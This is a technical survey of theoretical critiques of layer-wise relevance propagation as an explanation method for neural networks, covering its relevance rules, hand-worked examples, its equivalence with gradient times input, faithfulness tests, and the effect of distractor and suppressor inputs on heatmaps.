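# Theoretical critiques of layer-wise relevance propagation as a faithful account of a neural network's decisions

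## How relevance propagation works and what a faithful heatmap is (2015–2017)

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. It takes the score a network gives an answer, such as "cat" for a photograph, and passes it backwards layer by layer until every pixel has a share of it. Plotted in colour, the shares form a heatmap, which users read as showing which pixels mattered to the score. Researchers around the Technical University of Berlin and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute introduced LRP in 2015. A year later, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) listed applications to text documents, photographs of faces and recordings of brain activity in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*.

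Since 2016, a series of mostly mathematical results has cast doubt on whether such a heatmap describes what the network computed. The developers have answered some of these results and conceded others. The dispute depends on the exact form of the backward rules, so this section explains the rules first.

### The backward pass

The networks at issue consist of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer does not apply this function and outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, but LRP usually starts from the logit.

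Attribution means giving each input a number for its part in that score. For a linear model with score f(x) = Σ x_p·w_p, the part of input p is the term x_p·w_p. Samek and colleagues contrast this with sensitivity analysis, which uses the squared derivative w_p² and so ignores whether the feature is present in the image. Sensitivity analysis identifies which pixels would make a picture more or less like a scooter if they changed, whereas attribution in the developers' sense concerns how much each pixel contributes to the score for the scooter already there. A deep network's score does not come as a simple sum of input terms, because its hidden layers mix the inputs and its ReLUs set parts of the mixture to zero.

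Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, got around this by splitting the score one layer at a time. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to f(x). Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, and a neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from above. Under the conservation rule, the shares a neuron passes down must add up to its own relevance, so the total stays the same in every layer and the input relevances add up to f(x). Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compared this to electric current, which splits at each node of a circuit without any being lost.

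Conservation leaves open how a neuron divides its relevance, and here the rules differ. Write a_i for the output of neuron i, w_ij for the weight from i to the neuron j above it, and z_ij = a_i·w_ij for the contribution of i to j. Let z_j be the whole sum that enters j. The simplest rule, LRP-0, shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Trouble starts when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 2 from one input and −1.99 from another, the sum is 0.01, and the two inputs get 200 times and −199 times the neuron's relevance. The epsilon rule therefore adds a small stabilizing term ε to the denominator:

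R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

The stabilizer damps neurons with small sums the most and absorbs some of the relevance. Biases also absorb some, so in real networks this rule conserves relevance only approximately. In experiments on photographs, Bach and colleagues tried ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. The larger value gave coarser heatmaps with less negative relevance.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. With z⁺ for the positive part of a contribution and z⁻ for the negative part, it reads

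R_i = Σ_j ( α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻ ) · R_j

where α − β = 1 and β is not negative. (The 2015 paper wrote β with the opposite sign, so its α = 2, β = −1 is what later papers call LRP-α2β1.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 drops negative contributions altogether and leaves the z-plus rule:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ ) · R_j

ReLU activations are never negative, so in the hidden layers a contribution is positive only if its weight is positive. The gamma rule, added later, lies between LRP-0 and z-plus.

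### One network worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to see the rules part ways. Let the inputs be x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, with no biases:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1

h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 2·x2) = ReLU(−1 + 4) = 3

y = 2·h1 + h2 = 2 + 3 = 5

The output receives only positive contributions, 2 from h1 and 3 from h2, so in the upper layer LRP-0 and z-plus both assign relevance 2 to h1 and 3 to h2.

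LRP-0 and z-plus diverge one layer down. Neuron h1 received 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, a sum of 1. Under LRP-0, x1 gets 2/1 of h1's relevance of 2, which is 4, and x2 gets −1/1 of it, which is −2. Neuron h2 received −1 from x1 and 4 from x2, a sum of 3, and its relevance is also 3, so x1 gets −1 and x2 gets 4. The totals are 4 − 1 = 3 for x1 and −2 + 4 = 2 for x2. Z-plus drops the negative contributions, so all of h1's relevance goes to x1 and all of h2's goes to x2, giving totals of 2 and 3.

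| Rule | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| z-plus | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| α2β1 in the lower layer, z-plus above | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule with ε = 1 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 2.71 |

LRP-0 and z-plus both conserve the score exactly, but they rank x1 and x2 in opposite order of relevance. The epsilon rule with a stabilizer of 1, which is large for a network this small, loses almost half of the score and also reverses LRP-0's ranking.

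Bach and colleagues acknowledged in the founding paper that a decomposition satisfying conservation is not unique and may not be meaningful. In their example, dividing a linear model's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term gives every input the same sign as the prediction, including inputs that pulled against it. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, added the requirement that no relevance be negative. They showed that a further standard is still needed to choose an explanation, because two absurd heatmaps meet both requirements, one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and one that puts all of it on the first pixel.

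### What faithfulness could mean

That standard is usually called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that when the highlighted region seems wrong, an observer cannot tell from the heatmap whether the network used the wrong evidence or the method misreported the right evidence. A heatmap that sits neatly on the object is open to the same doubt, since a faulty method can highlight the object even when the network relied on something else.

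Nobody can directly observe a network's "reasoning process" to compare it with a heatmap, so researchers have tested for more modest properties. A heatmap should depend on the network's parameters, because they hold everything the network has learned. It should change when a user asks about a different class, at least where the network uses different evidence for the two classes. Altering an input of high relevance should also change the score more than altering one of low relevance.

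A faithful heatmap must depend on the network's parameters and on the class. A heatmap that ignores the trained weights cannot describe them, but one that varies with every weight may still vary in the wrong way. Agreement with interventions is closer to positive evidence, but it relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another. They report that this assumption is common in practice but do not endorse it. It fails in the small network above. Setting either x1 or x2 to zero lowers the score from 5 to 4, while setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The separate effects add up to 2 but the joint effect is 5, so no pair of relevance values can match every intervention and also sum to the score.

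For these reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to any explanation method. They ask for degrees of faithfulness, measured for particular models or kinds of input, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, but found no agreed protocol for measuring faithfulness.

### Four tests

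The occlusion test applies the demand about interventions. An experimenter removes inputs in order of relevance, highest first, and records how far the class score falls. Bach and colleagues began with handwritten digits and flipped the sign of each pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to photographs. They overwrote patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, a hundred patches per image, and averaged the fall in score over all steps and images. A steep fall counts in favour of the heatmap, on the premise, stated in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), that a good explanation gives the highest values to the features that most affect the prediction. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses a version of the test that tracks the drop in the class logit. Montavon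 and colleagues warned in their 2017 tutorial that the result also depends on how inputs are removed. In the small network, zeroing either input lowers the score by one point, so the test is a tie. Flipping the sign of x1 instead leaves the score at 5, and flipping the sign of x2 raises it to 6.

For the parameter randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) keep the input fixed and replace the network's trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down to the input or in one layer at a time. They compare the heatmaps from before and after using the rank correlation of the pixel values, with and without their signs, and standard measures of image similarity. A heatmap that hardly changes when the weights are randomized cannot help anyone find a fault in those weights. A large change proves less, since a heatmap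 can respond to the weights and still misdescribe them. The choice of similarity measure also matters, because the measures disagree when a heatmap keeps its outline but the signs of its pixel values change haphazardly.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) use the random-logit test, which keeps the image and the network fixed and measures how similar the heatmap for the correct class is to the heatmap for a randomly chosen class. A classifier separates the classes in its last layer, so a method whose heatmaps ignore that layer cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. It is less clear how different the two heatmaps should be. A network that sorts photographs into single categories uses nearly all the same processing for every class, and Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, argue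 that some resemblance between heatmaps is therefore to be expected.

Arras and colleagues propose testing heatmaps on tasks where the relevant part of the input is known in advance, and checking how much of the relevance falls there. They use computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, with questions about them. If a question asks about the colour of one object, the relevance should fall on that object. Unlike in the occlusion test, the network sees unaltered images of the kind it learned from. However, the experimenter knows only which object settles the question, and the network may have reached its answer some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by human labels for this reason. The plain background is meant to address this objection by leaving the network little else to use, but how well it does so depends on the task.

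### What the developers claimed

Occlusion was the only one of these tests that existed when the developers first made their case for LRP. Samek and colleagues applied it in 2015 to 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. LRP's ordering of the patches lowered the score faster than the orderings from deconvolution (an older way of projecting a network's activity back onto the image) and from heatmaps of gradient size. On one collection, the gradient heatmaps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues also measured the heatmaps' clutter by file size. LRP's heatmaps compressed best, which is evidence that they were less cluttered, but a wrong heatmap can be uncluttered too.

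LRP's developers regularly argued that it produced less noise than the gradient. In their 2016 summary, Samek and colleagues showed a photograph of a scooter for which sensitivity analysis highlighted stretches of empty street, while LRP highlighted only scooter-like shapes. Montavon and colleagues added in 2017 that gradients jump where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to the next, whereas z-plus relevances change smoothly. The developers also presented LRP as class-specific. According to *What is relevant in a text document?*, LRP redistributes the score of each possible class separately, so each class has its own relevances, which sum to its score.

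Bach and colleagues called their rules heuristic and left open whether sharing relevance in proportion to contributions had an analytical justification. By the end of 2015, Montavon and colleagues had offered one, deep Taylor decomposition, which derives z-plus and related rules from a Taylor expansion at each neuron. Their 2017 tutorial recommended these rules as the default and described them as "well understood theoretically".

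## The epsilon rule equals gradient times input (2016–2018)

LRP's developers recommended it partly as an alternative to the gradient, which they found noisy and suited to a different question. In 2016, two groups showed that LRP's simplest rule is the gradient multiplied by the input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues at Stanford derived the result in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), which introduced DeepLIFT, a competing attribution method. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues at TU Berlin proved it in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016). Klaus-Robert Müller was also an author of the founding LRP paper.

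Gradient times input gives each input x_p the value x_p · ∂y/∂x_p, where ∂y/∂x_p is the rate at which the class score y changes with x_p. Deep learning libraries compute all these rates in one backward pass, using the chain rule. Unlike LRP, gradient times input uses no division or conservation rule, so the match between the two methods is not obvious from the formulas.

### Why the denominators cancel

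Take LRP-0, the epsilon rule with ε = 0. As before, z_j is the whole sum that enters neuron j, bias included, and a_j = f(z_j) is the neuron's output. Write the relevance of every neuron as its output times some factor c:

R_j = a_j · c_j

The output neuron's relevance is the score itself, so its factor is 1. For the layer below, put this expression into the LRP-0 rule:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · a_j·c_j = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · c_j

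The relevance of neuron i is again its output times a factor, and that factor is

c_i = Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · c_j

A ReLU neuron with a positive sum passes the sum on unchanged, so a_j / z_j = 1. With a negative sum it outputs zero, so a_j / z_j = 0. The derivative of ReLU takes the same two values, 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, which means that

c_i = Σ_j w_ij · f′(z_j) · c_j

This is the chain rule for the derivative of y with respect to a_i. The factor starts at 1 because the derivative of y with respect to itself is 1, so it equals ∂y/∂a_i in every layer. At the input, the relevance is therefore R_p = x_p · ∂y/∂x_p.

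LRP-0 divides each neuron's relevance by the neuron's sum. That relevance already contains the neuron's output as a factor, and an active ReLU's output equals its sum, so the two cancel. Shrikumar and colleagues showed this for two successive layers, and Kindermans and colleagues extended it to the whole network by recursion. The result also holds with max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a group, because LRP sends all the relevance to that value, and the derivative is 1 for it and 0 for the others.

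The two-input network from the previous section confirms this. Both of its hidden neurons are active, so near the given input

y = 2·(2·x1 − 0.5·x2) + (−x1 + 2·x2) = 3·x1 + x2

The gradient is (3, 1) and the input is (1, 2), so gradient times input is (3, 2). The layer-by-layer calculation with LRP-0 gave the same relevances.

### Where the bias goes

Suppose h2 now has a bias of 1. Its sum rises from 3 to 4 and the score from 5 to 6. The bias is a constant, so the gradient is still (3, 1) and gradient times input still gives 3 and 2. LRP-0 gives the same values. Neuron h2 has relevance 4, and its sum is made up of −1 from x1, 4 from x2 and 1 from the bias, so it passes relevances of −1, 4 and 1 back to them. The input relevances still sum to 5, and the remaining 1 of the score goes to the bias.

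Both proofs from 2016 need the bias in the denominator. Shrikumar and colleagues assume this outright, while Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as an extra input neuron whose output is always 1. Without the bias in the denominator, h2 divides by 3 instead of 4, and the inputs get relevances of 2.67 and 3.33. These add up to the full score of 6, but they no longer equal gradient times input, and x2 now ranks above x1. In a network with biases, then, the simple rule can usually distribute the whole score among the inputs or equal gradient times input, but not both.

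### Tanh, sigmoid and other activations

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) generalized the result to any activation function f in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Their proof by induction follows the steps above. When ε is negligible, the epsilon rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces each neuron's derivative f′(z). The rule equals the input times the true gradient wherever the ratio and the derivative are equal.

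Shrikumar and colleagues state that the equivalence holds for piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but at an input of 8 its slope is 0 while its ratio of output to input is 6/8. The equivalence requires the activation to be a straight line through the origin on each side of zero, as ReLU is.

The epsilon rule works acceptably with tanh, an S-shaped function. Because tanh passes through the origin, the ratio f(z)/z is its average slope between 0 and z. At z = 3, this ratio is about 0.33, although the slope at z = 3 itself is only about 0.01. The epsilon rule therefore still passes relevance through a tanh neuron whose output is near its upper limit, while gradient times input passes almost none.

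The rule fails with sigmoid neurons because they output 0.5 when their sum is zero. The ratio of output to sum is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, though the slope at both points is about 0.25. A tiny change in the sum can thus reverse the sign of a very large ratio. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule did not produce meaningful heatmaps for digit classifiers with sigmoid or softplus neurons (softplus is a smoothed ReLU whose output is also nonzero when the sum is zero). Relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, and they suspect that these large ratios are the cause.

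### What a non-zero epsilon changes

In practice, ε is rarely zero. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) shows that an active ReLU with output z then contributes a factor of z/(z + ε), where the gradient has a factor of 1. With ε = 0.01, this factor is about 0.99 for an output of 1 and 0.5 for an output of 0.01. The factors multiply from layer to layer.

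This explains the reversed ranking in the earlier table for ε = 1. The factor is 1/2 at h1, whose output is 1, and 3/4 at h2, whose output is 3. Since x1 gets its positive relevance through h1, the heavier damping there makes x2 rank above x1.

Bassi and colleagues regard the damping as useful noise removal. They train image classifiers to disregard backgrounds by penalizing relevance there. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, with a number added to the background that revealed the breed, a version that penalized gradient times input scored only 0.55 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Their Selective ISNet, which uses the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01, reached about 0.80. On simple digits the gap was small, with accuracies of 0.949 and 0.967. The experiment is good evidence that damped heatmaps are easier to train on in deep networks, but it does not establish that they describe a trained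 network better.

By contrast, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the value of ε as somewhat arbitrary and warns that it can add noise or dampen the explanation. The paper favors gradient times input because that method has no denominator to stabilize.

A large ε can also produce different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function. If we divide the weights entering h1 by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, the network's function and gradient times input do not change. But the output of h1 falls from 1 to 0.1, so with ε = 1 its factor falls from 1/2 to 1/11. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, says that LRP avoids this problem only for its standard rules on certain architectures. The example suggests that even the standard epsilon rule avoids it only when ε is negligible.

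### What the rule inherits from the gradient

Some of the properties that LRP-0 inherits from gradient times input count in its favor. The gradient of a logit depends on that logit's own weights and on every active path below them, so LRP-0 can respond both to the class and to the parameters of all layers. If the small network had a second class with logit h1 − h2, the relevances for that class would be 3 and −5, compared with 3 and 2 for the original class.

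Kindermans and colleagues go further and call gradient times input a valid decomposition of the function a ReLU network computes, provided the data contain no noise or distracting patterns. For any one input, each ReLU is either on or off, so the network performs a fixed linear operation, and gradient times input lists the terms of that operation. The claim is therefore right as arithmetic, and it gives LRP-0 a clearer meaning than most attribution rules have.

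That meaning is local because the linear operation stays the same only within one linear region, the set of inputs that switch on the same ReLUs. Users usually want to know about larger changes. Ancona and colleagues nevertheless classify gradient times input as a global method, one that measures what a feature contributes compared with its absence. It measures that contribution exactly in a linear model.

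In a deep network, gradient times input estimates an input's contribution by assuming that the slope at its current value holds down to zero. In the small network, x1 has a slope of 3 and a value of 1, so its relevance of 3 implies that removing it will lower the score by 3. As x1 falls, the score drops at that rate from 5 to 3.5, until h1 switches off at x1 = 0.5. Lowering x1 further only removes its negative effect on h2, so the score rises back to 4. Removing x1 therefore lowers the score by only 1.

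Because the formula compares the input with zero, the heatmap also depends on how the data are coded. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, study a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable model of chaos. In the original coordinates, the system never visits the state where all three variables are zero. After the usual rescaling, zero represents the average state, so the same formula compares the input with a different state.

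Gradients are also uninformative where a neuron has switched off. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a hidden ReLU outputs 2 and the network outputs 0.5 when both inputs are zero, their normal value. Setting both inputs to −1 turns the ReLU off and lowers the network's output to 0.1. Both gradients are then zero, so gradient times input assigns the inputs nothing, even though they caused the drop. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's output with its output for a reference input, here all zeros, and divides the change of −0.4 between the inputs as −0.13 and −0.27.

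They found a similar failure in a network trained to detect whether two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, occur together in a DNA sequence of 200 letters. On a sequence containing both, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA. Although they were testing their own method, DeepLIFT, they had planted the patterns themselves, so they knew what a good explanation should find.

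### Shattered gradients

The locality problem gets worse with depth. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) reports that gradients increasingly resemble white noise as feedforward ReLU networks get deeper. This happens much less in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past some of the layers above it. The paper is about the difficulty of training, but the finding also matters for heatmaps, because if the gradient changes erratically between two nearly identical pictures, so does the heatmap from LRP-0.

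A noisy heatmap may still accurately show the slopes of a jagged function. But each slope then holds only over a very small region, so it is of little use for predicting how the network's output would change if someone removed an object from the picture.

Ancona and colleagues note that multiplying the gradient by the input often sharpens the heatmap, but that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original image. Outlines in the image tend to appear in the product too. LRP-0 differs from the gradient only by this multiplication, so the early demonstrations that LRP gives tidier heatmaps than the gradient alone are weak evidence for LRP-0 in particular.

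LRP's developers criticized gradient times input, which they called simple Taylor decomposition. On handwritten digits, 38% of the relevance it assigned was negative, far more than they thought the pixels justified. It also did worse than LRP-α2β1 in an occlusion test on digits. Because gradient times input is equivalent to LRP-0 in a ReLU network without biases, both criticisms also apply to LRP-0 in such networks.

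### The experiments of Ancona and colleagues

Ancona and colleagues compared the epsilon rule, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and occlusion. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. The paper's version of occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in the score.

A method passes their test, Sensitivity-n, if the attributions of any n features add up to the change in the score when all n are set to zero. They proved that none of the five methods can pass for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot express how features interact, as the small network showed.

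To measure how close each method comes to passing, they drew 100 random sets of n features for each input and correlated the summed attributions with the measured changes. They repeated this for values of n from one up to about 80% of the features, and averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset. The models included small digit classifiers with four kinds of activation, Inception V3 (a large photograph classifier), and two classifiers of film reviews.

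With ReLUs, the epsilon rule and gradient times input performed identically, as the proof implies. With sigmoid and softplus neurons, the epsilon rule failed. More surprisingly, in one digit classifier with tanh neurons, gradient times input came closer than the other gradient-based methods, including the epsilon rule, to occlusion, which measures the effect of removing single pixels. Replacing the slope at a point with an average slope therefore did not bring the heatmap closer to that effect in this classifier.

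Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation fell as the sets of features grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for measuring the combined effect of many features. On Inception V3, however, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect, and their heatmaps were noisy. One of the film-review classifiers was so shallow that it behaved almost linearly. On that model, all the methods, including the epsilon rule, agreed and scored near the maximum.

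### One rule or the whole family

The developers replied that the equivalence concerns only one rule. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) call it inaccurate to say that LRP equals gradient times input. They write that this holds only when ε = 0 and the network's only nonlinear parts are ReLU and max pooling. They describe the theorem correctly. The z-plus rule, for instance, ranks the small network's two inputs in the opposite order.

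Their evidence comes from LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and use gates to control what they remember. A gate multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1. Gradient times input credits the gate and the signal each with the entire product, which doubles the total. The developers' preferred variant, LRP-all, assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues tested both methods by deleting up to three words from film reviews, starting with the most relevant. On a scale where random deletion scores 0 and deletion guided by occlusion scores 100, LRP-all scored 97 and gradient times input scored 66. They also dismissed Ancona and colleagues' LSTM results as inconclusive because those experiments used the ordinary gradient at the gates.

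The gap of 31 points shows that an LRP method can differ from gradient times input and do better. The result for ReLU networks still holds, since LRP-all uses the epsilon rule in its linear layers and differs at the gates and the S-shaped activations. Three other ways of dividing relevance at the gates did far worse than gradient times input, scoring 15, −1 and −3. On an artificial task where an LSTM subtracted one number from another, the correct relevances were known, and both LRP-all and gradient times input recovered them almost perfectly.

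Higgs and colleagues compared LRP rules with gradient times input on a ReLU network, the Lorenz-63 forecaster. Heatmap values from the epsilon rule with ε = 0.1 had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. Using the gamma rule in one layer left the correlation at 0.95, while using LRP-α1β0 in that layer lowered it to 0.68. The network is small, with three inputs, so these figures may not carry over to image classifiers. They suggest that the developers' reply is stronger for rules that discard negative contributions than for rules that only favour positive ones.

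The equivalence also applies to part of a composite rule, which uses different LRP rules in different layers. When the top layers of a ReLU network use LRP-0, the relevance that reaches the layers below is each neuron's output times its gradient, and the rules in those layers start from that product. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by LRP's developers, describes LRP as a kind of gradient smoothing built into a single backward pass. LRP-0 leaves the gradient unchanged, so the smoothing must come from ε or from changing how the rules weigh positive and negative contributions, and the equivalence does not justify those changes.

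### The equivalence in later work

Researchers now treat the result as settled. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) uses the equivalence of the epsilon rule and gradient times input in ReLU networks to prove that the rule assigns each feature its independent first-order effect and omits its interactions with other features. Sixt and Landgraf have since extended the equivalence to all rules derived from constant root points.

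Other papers use this equivalence to choose a rule. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022) describes the epsilon rule as similar to gradient times input and prefers a rule it describes as robust to shattered gradients. The epsilon rule later scored poorly on the CLEVR scenes, which is consistent with that choice.

The equivalence has also made LRP easier to program. Ancona and colleagues computed the epsilon rule in a few lines of code by replacing the derivative of each activation function in a standard library. Bassi and colleagues built on the same idea with LRP-Flex, which changes only the backward step of each ReLU and works for any network whose hidden layers have no other nonlinear function. It needs about a tenth of the code of their earlier version. Researchers studying language models use modified gradients in a similar way.

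## Relevance on inputs that carry no signal (2016–2023)

In 2016, Kindermans and colleagues called gradient times input a valid decomposition only for data without noise or distracting patterns, a condition that real data usually break. They showed that LRP can mislead on such data even when the model is linear, so the problem does not depend on depth or ReLUs.

The idea came from brain imaging, where Stefan Haufe, Sven Dähne and others warned in 2014 that a linear model can put large weights on measurements that carry no information about what it predicts. Dähne later wrote the 2016 paper with Kindermans, Schütt and Müller.

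### A model that subtracts a distractor

Suppose one microphone records a speaker and some traffic, and a second records only the traffic. Call the speaker's signal s and the traffic d, for distractor, and let the two be independent. The inputs are then x1 = s + d and x2 = d, and a linear model can recover the signal by subtraction:

y = x1 − x2 = s

With s = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are x1 = 4 and x2 = 3, and the output is 1. LRP-0 multiplies each input by its weight, 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, which gives relevances of 4 and −3. These add up to the output, as conservation requires. But x2 contains nothing about the speaker, and its relevance is three times the size of the output.

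The traffic cancels in the output but not in the heatmap. LRP-0's relevances are the sum of a signal part, (1, 0), and a distractor part, (3, −3). Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, blame this second part for the noisy look of LRP-0 heatmaps. It also makes the heatmap change with the traffic while the signal and the output stay the same:

| Signal s | Distractor d | Inputs | LRP-0 | z-plus | Proposed correction |
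|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4, 3 | 4, −3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −2, −3 | −2, 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The z-plus rule appears to solve the problem in the first row only because the distractor's contribution through x2 is negative there. When d changes sign, z-plus gives all the relevance to the input that carries no signal.

Conservation does not determine which relevance scores are right, because every pair of the form (4 − t, t − 3) adds up to 1. In deep Taylor decomposition, choosing t means choosing a root point, the point around which the method expands the function. LRP-0 uses t = 0, which treats the entire input as signal. Setting t = 3, the actual amount of traffic, gives (1, 0). The weights are the same in either case, so nobody can find the right t from the model alone.

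### Estimating the signal from the data

Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate the direction of the signal from the training data. For a linear neuron with weights w, their estimate is

a = cov[x]·w / (wᵀ·cov[x]·w)

Here cov[x] is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The numerator is the covariance of each input with the neuron's output, and the denominator is the variance of that output, so each entry of a is the average change in one input when the output rises by 1.

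If s and d each have variance 1, then x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The denominator is 1, so a = (1, 0). The correction then multiplies the weights by a entry by entry, giving w⊙a = (1, 0). Multiplying this by the output of 1 assigns all the relevance to x1. The second input gets none because it does not vary with the output.

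In a deep network, the 2017 paper estimates *a* in the same way for every neuron. PatternNet replaces the weights with *a* during the backward pass and produces a picture of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution replaces them with *w*⊙*a* and produces a heatmap of contributions. For ReLU neurons, the paper estimates *a* separately for inputs that switch the neuron on and inputs that leave it off, since the network needs to cancel distractors only when the neuron is on.

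The evidence in the 2016 paper was preliminary. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8. LRP-0's heatmaps were crisp without noise, partly because black pixels have the value zero and get no relevance, but they deteriorated as the noise increased. An early version of the correction held up better but often gave the black areas beside a digit more relevance than the digit itself. That makes sense for the gap at the top of a 4, where an extra stroke would produce a 9. However, the paper compared the heatmaps by eye, which could not show whether the network relied on such gaps.

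### Tests on a photograph classifier

In their 2017 paper, Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They estimated the signal directions on half of the training images and reported results on 50,000 validation images.

In their first experiment, Kindermans and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the signal from a single neuron's input and measured how well the best linear combination of the remainder could still predict the neuron's output. If the estimate captures all of the signal, the remainder should not help predict the output. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction did little better than using a random direction. The learned directions removed much more of the correlation, which suggests that many neurons in a real network cancel distractors. The measure favours the learned directions, though,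 because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by optimizing it.

In the second experiment, an occlusion test, they replaced patches of the image with their average colour and tracked the probability of the original class. PatternAttribution, with its separate estimates for active and inactive neurons, produced the fastest fall by a large margin. But the simpler estimate, which solves the microphone example, did slightly worse than LRP-0, so solving the linear case was not enough to improve the heatmaps of a deep network.

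Sixt and colleagues later found that PatternAttribution also loses information from the later layers, a problem it shares with other rules.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like x2, which has no statistical relationship with the target but improves predictions when combined with other inputs, a suppressor variable. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A blood marker may indicate a disease but have different normal levels in men and women. A model can diagnose the disease better by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees sex marked as "important" may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

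Haufe led this work, and Müller was again a co-author. They proposed that, at minimum, a method should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the target. To test methods against this requirement, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each, at several noise levels. The images had 8 × 8 pixels, with the signal in the upper and lower left corners and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. Any importance assigned to the right half was therefore a mistake by their definition.

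They trained linear classifiers on these images and scored each method by how reliably it ranked signal pixels above the others, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. When the signal was strongest and the classifiers were almost always right, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to 1. So did two methods for whole models, the linear pattern (the covariance of each input with the output) and FIRM, which measures how much the expected output varies with a feature. LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, stayed near 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle a feature's values. LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the others, scored in between. LRP gave much more relevance to the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left, which held only signal.

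The pattern methods had an advantage because the correct answer in this benchmark is the pattern they estimate. Their heatmaps for single images also looked much like their average heatmaps over all images and barely resembled the image being explained. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the whole training set dominate these heatmaps, which would be a weakness in a method meant to explain individual decisions.

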